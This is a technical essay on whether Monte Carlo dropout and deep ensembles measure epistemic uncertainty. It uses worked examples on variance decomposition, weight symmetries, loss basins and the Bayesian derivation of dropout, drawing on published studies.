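# Whether Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty

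## Epistemic uncertainty in regression and two ways to estimate it

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are two methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the function's outputs come close to the answers in a dataset. An ordinary network returns a single number for each input, with no indication of how far off it may be. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one trained network many times and on each run switches off a random selection of its units, the small processing elements in its layers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several networks of the same design from different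 random starting points. Both methods produce multiple predictions for each input and measure their spread, which researchers usually report as epistemic uncertainty.

### Noise and ignorance

Regression is the task of predicting a number $y$ from an input $x$. The usual assumption is

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is a fixed but unknown function and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which may change from one input to the next.

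Suppose $x$ is the time a bus leaves and $y$ is the length of its journey in minutes. Then $f(x)$ is the average journey time for buses leaving at that time, and $\varepsilon$ is a particular day's deviation from that average, caused by things like red lights and slow boarding. An experienced driver knows the eight o'clock average almost exactly but still cannot tell whether tomorrow's trip will take 30 minutes or 38. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, the noise in the target that remains even if we know the true function. A passenger new to the city faces the same noise and also does not know the average. The passenger therefore also has *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the true function that more data or a better model could reduce.

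The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features the model is given. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that an extra feature can make a seemingly random outcome predictable, as the weather might for the bus. Once the set of features is fixed, they count as epistemic both uncertainty about whether the chosen family of functions contains a good enough candidate and uncertainty about which candidate is best. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, define epistemic uncertainty more narrowly, as uncertainty in the model's parameters, which enough data would explain away. Their definition leaves out the case where the family lacks the true function.

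### A posterior over one weight

The Bayesian way to express uncertainty about parameters is to put a probability distribution over them. One starts from a prior, a distribution fixed before seeing any data, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the posterior. A model with a single weight is enough to see this happen. Let $y = wx + \varepsilon$ with noise variance 1, and let the prior for $w$ be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After $n$ observations the posterior is again normal, with variance and mean

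$$v_n = \frac{1}{1+\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad m_n = v_n \sum_i x_i y_i.$$

If every observation is at $x = 1$, the variance of $w$ is $v_n = 1/(1+n)$. At a new input $x$ the model predicts $wx$, so uncertainty about $w$ contributes $x^2 v_n$ to the variance of the prediction, and the noise contributes 1. At $x = 3$ the values are as follows.

| Observations | Posterior variance of $w$ | Epistemic variance at $x=3$ | Total predictive variance at $x=3$ |
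|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

As observations accumulate, the epistemic variance falls toward zero and the total variance approaches 1, the variance of the noise. The formula for $v_n$ depends on the inputs but not on the observed outputs, so the variance shrinks at the same rate whether or not the observations resemble a line. At $x=0$ the epistemic variance is zero even before any data arrive, because every line in the model passes through the origin. Posterior variance therefore measures uncertainty about $w$ assuming the model is right.

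A network with millions of weights has no such formula. Kendall and Gal note that Bayes' rule then requires a normalising quantity that cannot be evaluated analytically, so some approximation is needed. Gal and Ghahramani justify treating random dropout masks as draws from an approximate posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative that is simpler to implement than a network with a distribution over its weights.

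### Splitting the variance of a prediction

Both methods produce a collection of networks. A network with weights $\theta$ predicts a mean $\mu(x,\theta)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2(x,\theta)$ at input $x$. The noise variance usually comes from a *variance head*, an extra output of the network. It learns from the observed answers, without true noise variances, through a loss function that scores the predicted mean and variance together. The combined prediction is the distribution of $y$ that results from picking a network at random and drawing $y$ from the distribution it predicts.

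For one network, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma^2(x,\theta) + \mu(x,\theta)^2$. Averaging over the collection gives

$$\mathbb{E}[y^2] = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma^2(x,\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mu(x,\theta)^2].$$

Subtracting the square of the overall mean, $(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mu(x,\theta)])^2$, leaves the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma^2(x,\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mu(x,\theta)).$$

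The predictive variance is the mean of the networks' noise variances plus the variance of their mean predictions. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) derived this split for Bayesian neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, and treated the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. The variance of the mean predictions at one input is the *disagreement*. It differs from *weight spread*, which is how widely a method's sampled weights are distributed, regardless of their predictions.

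The identity is algebraic and holds for any collection of networks, even one whose members are all wrong in the same way. Calling the disagreement "epistemic" further assumes that the collection represents the possibilities the data leave open, which the algebra does not establish.

### The two procedures

Monte Carlo dropout, with the variance head that Kendall and Gal added to it, works like this:

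1. Train one network with dropout. At each training step, switch off each unit in the layers concerned with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and keep it with probability $q = 1-p$. (Gal and Ghahramani write $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit.)
2. To predict at $x$, leave dropout on. Draw a random mask, meaning a fresh choice of which units to switch off, and record the outputs $\mu_1(x)$ and $\sigma_1^2(x)$.
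3. Repeat with new masks until there are $T$ passes.
4. Take the average $\bar\mu(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mu_t(x)$ as the prediction.
5. Compute the disagreement, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mu_t(x)^2 - \bar\mu(x)^2$, and the mean noise variance, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2(x)$. Their sum is the predictive variance.

Gal and Ghahramani's original version added the same constant at every input instead of using a variance head. They calculated the constant from the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the size of the dataset and an assumed length-scale for the function.

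For a deep ensemble the steps are:

1. Choose the number of members $M$; Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend 5. Give every member the same design, with one output for the mean and a variance head.
2. Initialise the weights of each member from a different random seed.
3. Train each member separately on the whole dataset, in its own random order, with a loss that scores the predicted mean and variance together (the Gaussian negative log-likelihood).
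4. At $x$, collect the pairs $\mu_m(x), \sigma_m^2(x)$ for $m = 1,\dots,M$.
5. Predict $\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x)$, with variance $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\right)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)$.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every ensemble member on the full dataset because deep networks typically do better with more data, and they relied on random initialisation and data shuffling to make the members differ. An ensemble requires $M$ training runs, while dropout requires one, plus $T$ forward passes for each prediction.

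Splitting the predictive variance into the same two terms is now standard practice for both methods. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) explains both methods for devices that measure the pulse with light, and applies the split to each. The guide incorrectly describes the combined ensemble prediction as Gaussian. An equal mixture of Gaussians with different means can have several peaks, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues only approximate it by a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

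### One input, five predictions

Suppose five ensemble members predict how long the eight o'clock bus journey will take. Their means are 30, 34, 31, 37 and 33 minutes, and their noise variances are 16, 25, 20, 9 and 30 square minutes.

The combined prediction is $165/5 = 33$ minutes. The means deviate from it by $-3$, $1$, $-2$, $4$ and $0$, so the disagreement is $(9+1+4+16+0)/5 = 6$. The mean noise variance is $100/5 = 20$, so the predictive variance is 26, a standard deviation of about 5.1 minutes. The square roots of the two parts, 2.4 and 4.5, do not sum to 5.1 because only the variances add. A passenger planning a connection needs the standard deviation of 5.1 minutes. A transport office deciding whether to time more eight o'clock journeys needs the disagreement of 6, since only that part could shrink with more data. Five dropout passes with the same outputs would give the same results.

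A variance estimated from five members is imprecise. If the members' means follow a normal distribution, its standard error is about 71% of the true variance, compared with 20% for fifty members. Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ would also raise the estimate from 6 to 7.5. Comparisons between small ensembles at a single input therefore deserve little weight, while averages over many inputs are steadier.

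### Variance or entropy

The main alternative to variance as a summary is differential entropy, which measures the spread of a continuous distribution in units of information. Like variance, it splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that both splits are forms of the law of total variance, in different geometries. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) ties the choice between the two measures to the loss function. Variance is the natural measure under squared error, and entropy is the natural measure under log loss, which scores a forecast by the probability density it assigned to the outcome.

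*An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) compares the two measures against a list of properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. In the 2025 preprint, Bülte and colleagues prove that the variance terms are never negative, while entropy can assign a negative value to aleatoric uncertainty. The sign of the entropy can depend on the unit of measurement. In the bus example, Gaussian noise with a variance of 20 square minutes has an entropy of 2.92 in minutes and −1.18 in hours. The entropy-based epistemic term can also fall when every network's noise variance rises by the same amount, even though the networks differ as much as before. For Gaussian predictions, the variance-based term does not change.

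They show that the epistemic part of the variance depends only on differences between predicted means. Suppose all five members predict 33 minutes, with noise variances of 4, 4, 20, 36 and 36. The variance splits into 20 aleatoric and 0 epistemic, although the members disagree widely about how erratic the bus is. Five identical networks that each predict a noise variance of 20 would give the same split. Bülte and colleagues still prefer variance because it satisfies more of their axioms and is easier to interpret, but they acknowledge that other axioms are possible and that a practical comparison remains to be done. Ignoring disagreement about noise is tolerable when measuring uncertainty about the true function $f$, because members can disagree about the size of the noise without disagreeing about $f$.

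### Three quantities under one name

A formula for the disagreement does not determine what value the disagreement should have. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that researchers use the two terms in different ways and so treat distinct quantities as the same. Researchers use at least three quantities as targets for an epistemic estimate. In the one-weight model with nine observations at $x=1$, each has a definite value at that input.

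*Posterior variance* is the variance of the prediction under the exact posterior, here $1/(1+9) = 0.10$. For real networks, researchers compare an approximation with a near-exact *reference posterior*. They compute this reference with a Gaussian process (a model that puts a probability distribution directly over functions) or with long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from a posterior.

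*Variance over repeated training* is how much the fitted prediction would vary if the model were retrained on new datasets from the same source. The fitted weight is 0.9 times the average of the nine observations, and that average has variance $1/9$, so this variance is $0.81/9 = 0.09$. The data fully determine the fit in this model, so its prediction varies only between training sets (*data variance*). A neural network's prediction also varies with its random initialisation and data order (*seed variance*).

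*Expected squared error* is the average of $(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2$ over repeated training with different seeds and datasets, where $f$ is the true function and $\hat f$ is the fitted one. It equals the variance of the predictions plus the square of the *bias*, the gap between the true function and the average prediction. For example, if the true weight is 2 and the fitted weight has variance 0.09 and averages 1.8 because the prior pulls it toward zero, its expected squared error is $0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use "epistemic uncertainty" in this broad sense of expected deviation from the truth.

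| True weight | Posterior variance | Variance over repeated training | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Only the expected squared error depends on the true weight. Averaged over true weights drawn from the prior, it equals the posterior variance, exactly 0.10. So a Bayesian who trusts the prior can use the posterior variance to forecast squared error, and will be right on average over the cases that the prior makes likely. A true weight of 5 is five standard deviations from the prior mean, and the expected squared error there is more than three times the forecast.

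### Tests of a good estimate

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. If the training set doubles, the disagreement should fall while the mean noise variance settles near $\sigma^2(x)$, as in the table for the one-weight model.

Epistemic uncertainty should also grow away from the data, both beyond the range of the training inputs and in gaps between regions that contain data. Higher uncertainty in such a gap is called *in-between uncertainty*. In 2018 Depeweg and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on 750 inputs clustered around −4, 0 and 4, and their entropy-based epistemic estimate was high between the clusters, where data were sparse. In a simulated control problem from the same paper, however, the estimate peaked in a corner where the system was hard to learn, although the data were scarcest in another corner.

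The remaining test is whether the estimate is larger at inputs where the prediction is far from $f(x)$. This is hard to check on real data, where $f$ is unknown and the observed squared error includes noise. Researchers often use indirect tasks instead, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data or declining to predict where uncertainty is high. Jiménez and colleagues consider success at these tasks weak evidence, because detection also depends on how the inputs have shifted, and declining to predict benefits from total uncertainty, including noise. They prefer simulation, where one knows the true function and can draw new datasets at will.

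An estimate can pass the tests on data and distance and still greatly understate the error. Suppose the truth is $f(x) = x^2$, and someone fits the one-weight line to 99 observations at $x=1$. The epistemic variance shrinks to 0.01 at $x=1$ and grows to 0.09 at $x=3$, as it should. But at $x=3$ the line predicts 2.97 on average, while the true value is 9, about twenty epistemic standard deviations away.

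## Spread in weights and spread in predictions

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles measure disagreement using only the sampled networks' outputs. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that for nearly all tasks a distribution over weights matters only through the resulting distribution over predictions. The spread in weights need not match the spread in predictions, because weights that are far apart can compute the same function and weights that are close together can give very different predictions.

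### Distant weights, identical functions

A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Take a network with two such units:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x).$$

With $w_1=1$, $w_2=-1$ and $a_1=a_2=1$, one unit is active for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs, and the network computes $f(x)=|x|$. Swapping the units only reverses the order of the two terms in the sum, so the function is still $|x|$.

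The weights $(w_1,w_2,a_1,a_2)$ are $(1,-1,1,1)$ before the swap and $(-1,1,1,1)$ after it. Each vector has length 2, and the distance between them is 2.83. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0, so the two networks would look unrelated to someone who compared only their weights.

Averaging the two networks' predictions gives $|x|$ again. Averaging their weights gives $(0,0,1,1)$, a network that outputs zero everywhere.

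A hidden layer with 20 units has $20!$, or about $2.4\times10^{18}$, orderings that all compute the same function, so a method can visit only a few of them without affecting its predictions. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) cites a 2023 proof that, because of such symmetries, sampling a few posterior modes (peaks of the posterior) is enough to target the exact predictive distribution.

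ReLU networks have other symmetries too. Doubling a unit's incoming weight $w$ and halving its outgoing weight $a$ leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with more units than it needs can also split one unit into several. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses this case in detail. For example, one unit with $w=a=1$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Two units, one with $w=a=0.6$ and the other with $w=a=0.8$, together compute the same function because $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$. The squared weights sum to 2 in both cases, so weight decay penalises them equally. The unit can be split in any proportion, so a continuous range of weights gives the same function.

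Rügamer proves that in such networks the posterior over weights stays spread out even with unlimited data, although the posterior over functions narrows to a single function. He also trained networks on 64 to 16,384 observations from a known network with five hidden units. As the data grew, the predictions converged to the true function. The total variance of the weights stayed constant, but the variance within a single ordering of the hidden units vanished.

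Rügamer counts the leftover weight variance as epistemic uncertainty. This variance matters for procedures that use the weights directly, such as continual learning methods that estimate which weights are important. It does not change any prediction, and it is not uncertainty about the true function.

### Close weights, different predictions

Suppose a straight-line model predicts a coach's journey time from the distance, and its slope has a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes per kilometre. The standard deviation of the predicted time, in minutes, is then 0.1 times the distance in kilometres. The same spread in the slope therefore gives a standard deviation of 6 seconds for a 1-kilometre journey and 10 minutes for a 100-kilometre journey.

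The spread in predictions also depends on how the weights vary together. If the slope is exactly as uncertain as before, but the line also has an intercept that falls by 100 minutes whenever the slope rises by one minute per kilometre, all the sampled lines cross at 100 kilometres. The disagreement there is zero, while at 1 kilometre the standard deviation is 9.9 minutes.

In a network, the effect of a given weight spread also depends on the values of the other weights. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained pairs of image classifiers in which every weight has a mean and a standard deviation, and examined the point halfway between the two. In their widest networks, the standard deviations halfway were almost the same as at the two ends. Random noise of that size in the weights hardly affected accuracy at the ends, but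 halfway it removed most of the accuracy that the mean weights had without noise. This happened because the squared size of each hidden layer's output, relative to its input, was only about a quarter of its usual value there, so the same noise was about four times as large relative to the output.

### Masked copies and separate networks

Dropout defines an explicit distribution over weights. Foong and colleagues write it as

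$$\widehat{W} = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\epsilon),$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix that training has found and each entry of $\epsilon$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $p$. Every sampled network is a masked copy of the same weight set, and a weight that survives the mask has the same value in every copy. A layer of $K$ units has $2^K$ possible masks. For the $|x|$ network there are four, and they produce $|x|$, its right half, its left half and a flat zero.

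Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, write a deep ensemble as an equal mixture of point masses, with probability $1/M$ on the weights of each of its $M$ members. This formula describes the members already trained but gives no rule for what the next one would look like, so finding out requires another training run. Grogan and colleagues also note that different sets of weights may be algebraically equivalent or may represent entirely different functions, and the mixture formula does not distinguish these two cases.

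The $|x|$ network shows how little the weight spread tells us. Compare an "ensemble" made of the network and its swapped copy with the four masked copies at a dropout rate of 0.5:

| Collection | Sum of the weights' variances | Outputs at $x=3$ | Disagreement at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and swapped copy | 2.0 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| Four masked copies | 0.5 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2.25 |

The swapped pair has four times the weight variance but no disagreement in its predictions. Both methods measure only disagreement, so comparing them requires looking at its source. Dropout produces disagreement by removing parts of one trained network, while an ensemble produces it through separate training runs that ended in different functions.

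### One solution or several

A *solution* is the set of weights at which a training run settles, and its *basin* is the surrounding region of weights with similarly low loss. The usual argument for ensembles is that dropout explores the neighbourhood of one solution, while independent runs reach several. If so, the masked copies that dropout produces should resemble the original network, even at inputs where the data would allow quite different functions. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still uses this argument to explain why ensembles do better than methods that approximate a single peak of the posterior.

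*Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared trained image classifiers by the cosine similarity of their weights and by the fraction of test images they labelled differently. Some of the networks were trained from independent random starts. Others were sampled from around a single trained network by using dropout, moving in random directions, or drawing from Gaussian distributions fitted to the weights late in training. The samples around one network often differed greatly in their weights but made similar predictions, while independently trained networks differed in both. At a given accuracy, independent random starts produced more varied predictions than any of the methods of sampling around one network.

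Fort and colleagues show the dropout comparison in plots. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) give numerical results for a similar comparison in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. They measured disagreement between the sampled networks with mutual information, an entropy-based quantity that is zero when all the networks assign the same class probabilities. The table shows mutual information multiplied by 100. The value before the slash is for test images similar to the training images, and the value after it is for images from a different dataset.

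| Task and network | One network with dropout | Ten networks with dropout | Deep ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 392 weights | 26.1 / 22.2 | 36.6 / 52.5 | 19.3 / 62.6 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet-18 | 6.0 / 9.6 | 23.8 / 77.0 | 26.5 / 90.1 |
| TinyImageNet photographs, ResNet-18 | 9.5 / 13.5 | 41.9 / 93.2 | 44.7 / 108.5 |

For the two large networks, the ensemble's disagreement is more than four times that of a single dropout network on familiar images and at least eight times on unfamiliar ones. Applying dropout to ten separately trained networks closes most of the gap, which suggests that most of the disagreement comes from training the networks separately. The tiny MNIST network is an exception, because dropout disagreed more than the ensemble on familiar digits and less on unfamiliar images, the opposite of what a user would want. Dropout was also much less accurate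 there, at 83.3% against 95.3%, so part of its disagreement probably comes from the masks damaging the network.

The counter-argument is that masked subnetworks are also many functions, and they need not be alike. Foong and colleagues prove a result about ReLU networks with two hidden layers and dropout on the hidden units but not the inputs. For any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function on a bounded region, some such network has a dropout mean and variance arbitrarily close to them. (With one hidden layer this is impossible, because the dropout variance is a convex function of the input.) So a single set of weights can in principle produce large disagreement among its subnetworks in any part of the region. The theorem does not establish that training finds such weights, and in Foong and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks, the approximations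 could still be overconfident between clusters of data.

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested how much networks in a single basin can vary. An ordinary ensemble of five ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-100 reached 78.2% accuracy, against 73.4% for its average member. Five networks that shared early training and then continued with different data orders stayed in one basin, and their ensemble reached 75.9%. They also trained networks from the same shared point partly to imitate the members of an ordinary ensemble. These networks stayed in one basin too, and their ensemble reached 77.6%.

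A single basin can therefore contain functions nearly as varied as those from separate runs, but Lion and colleagues found them only with help from networks outside the basin. The result also does not show that dropout can find such varied functions. Lion and colleagues note that their own runs branched off early in training, while Fort and colleagues began sampling from a fully trained solution. Standard Monte Carlo dropout also samples only after training has finished.

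Disagreement is easy to produce if accuracy does not matter. Laurent and colleagues tested the Laplace method, which fits a Gaussian distribution around one trained network. On TinyImageNet, its disagreement on familiar images was 211.7, nearly five times the ensemble's, but its accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 65.4% for the ensemble. Disagreement is informative about the true function only when all the networks fit the data reasonably well.

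The experiments by Fort, Laurent, Lion and their colleagues all concern classification. Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav (2022), in *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials*, ran a small regression test. Their network had 64 hidden units and learned the energy between two particles as a function of distance. They trained it on 100 noise-free points from a narrow range of distances. For a reference posterior, they ran ten chains of the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

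A sampler that needed less computation, run as one chain that stayed around one solution, had the lowest error within the training range. Its error was 0.011 times the depth of the energy curve, compared with 0.025 for an ensemble of ten. Outside that range it was highly overconfident. When the same sampler was started from ten random points, it came close to the reference. The ensemble did too, although it understated the uncertainty at short distances. Since the two versions of the sampler differed only in the number of starting points, this is good evidence that covering several solutions matters in regression too. The evidence about dropout is indirect, because Thaler and colleagues did not include it in this test.

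### Removing the permutations

The $|x|$ network and its swapped copy look like two solutions with a barrier between them, because averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs zero. If the separate basins of independently trained networks all differed only by such swaps, an ensemble would be several copies of one function.

Researchers have therefore compared pairs of networks after reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2022 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that suitable reordering places independently trained solutions in a single low-loss basin. The evidence partly supports this conjecture. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that alignment brings the barrier between independently trained ResNets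 on CIFAR-10 close to zero, and that it works better for wider networks and worse for deeper ones. Ryum and Kang found that the barrier between mean networks falls with width even without reordering, once the predictions' confidence is recalibrated.

Larger groups of networks are harder to align than pairs. Lion and colleagues took random weighted averages of the weights of five CIFAR-10 networks. Before alignment, the averaged networks were 72 percentage points less accurate than the original five. The gap was 26 points after they aligned four of the networks to the fifth, and 15 points after they aligned all five together. On CIFAR-100, the gap after joint alignment was 41 points.

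Even if the conjecture is true, it does not mean that the members of an ensemble are the same function. Reordering a network's units leaves every output unchanged, so aligning the members of an ensemble does not change how much they disagree. A shared basin means that loss stays low along the line between two networks, but networks with low loss can still differ at individual inputs. The gain from 73.4% to 78.2% in Lion and colleagues' CIFAR-100 ensemble would be impossible if its members were reordered copies of one network. Laurent and colleagues compared 1,000 independently trained ResNet-18s in pairs and found no evidence that any two had nearly the same function. The survey's account of separate basins needs qualifying, because some of the barriers come from the ordering of the units, but its claim that random starts lead to different functions holds for these image classifiers.

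On simple regression problems, the members of an ensemble may learn nearly the same function despite their random starts. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) cites an example of this from Yarin Gal. Agreement is correct in the limiting case that Rügamer studies, where the network has exactly the right number of units and unlimited data have determined the function. Every member is then the true network with its units reordered. With little data, the same agreement would be false confidence, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the members' disagreement alone.

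## The argument that dropout samples a Bayesian posterior

Gal and Ghahramani argued that ordinary dropout training already performs approximate Bayesian inference. If they are right, the masked copies of a dropout network can be treated as samples from an approximate posterior, and their disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty with almost no extra computation. The disagreement alone would not justify treating the copies this way.

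### From a prior to the dropout loss

Gal and Ghahramani begin with a Gaussian process whose covariance function is an average over infinitely many random hidden units. Replacing that average with a finite sample of units turns the Gaussian process into a neural network with random weights. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, reaches the same result more directly by putting a prior on the weights of a network.

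In this model every weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/l^2$. Given the weights $W$, an observation $y$ is normally distributed with mean $f_W(x)$, the network's output, and variance $1/\tau$. The noise precision $\tau$ is large when there is little noise. A large prior length-scale $l$ keeps the weights small, and small input weights produce functions that change slowly with the input.

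The posterior over $W$ has no usable formula, so Gal and Ghahramani approximate it with a simpler distribution $Q$ over masked copies of a trainable matrix $M$. Each sample is $W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z)$, where the random mask $z$ zeroes each column of $M$ (the weights leaving one unit) with probability $p$.

The next step is to choose $M$ so that $Q$ is as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log Q(W) - \log P(W)]$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Writing the posterior out with Bayes' rule gives, for a dataset $D$ of $N$ examples,

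$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p(W|D)) = -\sum_{n=1}^N \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(y_n|x_n,W)] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p(W)) + \log p(D).$$

The term $\log p(D)$ makes the posterior intractable, but it does not depend on $M$, so minimising over $M$ does not require computing it. Of the remaining terms, the first is small when the sampled networks predict the data well, and the second is small when $Q$ is close to the prior.

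The first term still averages over every possible mask. Gal and Ghahramani estimate this average with one random mask per training example, redrawn at each step. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, which is enough for gradient-based training. With normal noise, $-\log p(y_n|x_n,W)$ is $\frac{\tau}{2}(y_n - f_W(x_n))^2$ plus a constant.

For the second term they use an approximation that holds for layers with many units, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p(W)) \approx \frac{q l^2}{2}\|M\|^2$ plus a constant, where $\|M\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The factor $q$ appears because each entry survives the mask with probability $q$. Dividing everything by $\tau N$ leaves

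$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^N \left(y_n - f_{\widehat W_n}(x_n)\right)^2 + \frac{q l^2}{2\tau N}\|M\|^2,$$

where $\widehat W_n$ is the masked weight set for example $n$. This is the ordinary dropout loss for regression, a squared error under random masks plus weight decay. Anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is therefore also fitting $Q$, and leaving dropout on at prediction time samples from it.

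### The noise precision identity

The two losses match only if the weight decay $\lambda$ equals $q l^2/(2\tau N)$. Rearranged, this gives the noise precision:

$$\tau = \frac{q\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

The original method adds the same noise variance, $1/\tau$, at every input. With 1,000 examples, a keep probability of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001, a length-scale of 1 gives a precision of 4.5 and a noise variance of 0.22. Increasing the length-scale to 2 raises the precision to 18 and lowers the noise variance to 0.056.

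The training loss depends on $l$ and $\tau$ only through $\lambda$, so both choices of length-scale produce the same trained network and the same disagreement. But they describe two Bayesian models with different posteriors. The second model's prior variance and noise variance are a quarter of the first's. In a linear model, this leaves the posterior mean unchanged and divides the posterior variance by four. Dropout's disagreement can match at most one of the two posterior variances, and the derivation does not determine which.

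### The regression experiments

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, using networks to extrapolate beyond the training period. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. Some used ReLU units and others Tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Gal and Ghahramani ran 1,000 masked passes for each prediction, although ten gave a reasonable estimate.

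No model continued the yearly cycle in the measurements. At one input far from the data, a ReLU network with dropout switched off for prediction gave a value of 0, which was clearly wrong, with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the same network was still wrong, but its uncertainty band was wide, as was that of a comparison Gaussian process. The ReLU network's uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data, while the TanH network's stayed bounded. Gal and Ghahramani explain that the two activation functions correspond to different covariance functions, and therefore to different prior assumptions about the function being modelled.

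They also found that TanH networks starting with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 differed in uncertainty early in training but became almost indistinguishable by the end. They took this as a sign that dropout's mean and variance converge to those of the Gaussian process it approximates. The evidence for that is thin, because it comes from plots of one dataset and two similar rates, and the Gaussian process in the plots used a squared exponential covariance function, which corresponds to neither network. The experiment supports the weaker claim that dropout can produce more uncertainty where a network extrapolates.

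Gal and Ghahramani trained small networks of 50 hidden units on ten standard regression datasets, with dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005. They scored each method by its test log-likelihood, the average log density it assigned to held-out answers. Dropout scored higher on all ten datasets than an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. On the Boston housing data, dropout scored −2.46, against −2.90 for the variational method and −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation. Setting the dropout rate to zero gave −2.59.

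A log-likelihood combines the accuracy of the mean, the noise variance and the disagreement among dropout samples in one number. Gal and Ghahramani chose the noise precision by searching for the value with the best validation log-likelihood, so some of the score reflects that tuning. A good score therefore shows that the predictive distribution was useful on data like the training data, but not that the disagreement matched a posterior variance.

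### An undefined divergence

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a fault in the derivation that Ghahramani had co-written. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$ to the prior is defined only if $Q$ gives zero probability to every set of weights that has zero probability under the prior. A normal prior gives zero probability to any single point, and $Q$ puts all its probability on single points. The divergence that dropout training supposedly minimises is therefore undefined.

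Gal and Ghahramani had met this difficulty in their appendix, where they replaced each point with a very narrow normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$. The divergence then exists, but it contains the term $-\log \sigma^2$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. They fixed $\sigma$ at around $10^{-33}$, too small to affect the computer's arithmetic, and treated the term as a constant. Gal also proposed replacing the normal prior with a discrete one on a finite grid of weight values, which makes the match with weight decay exact.

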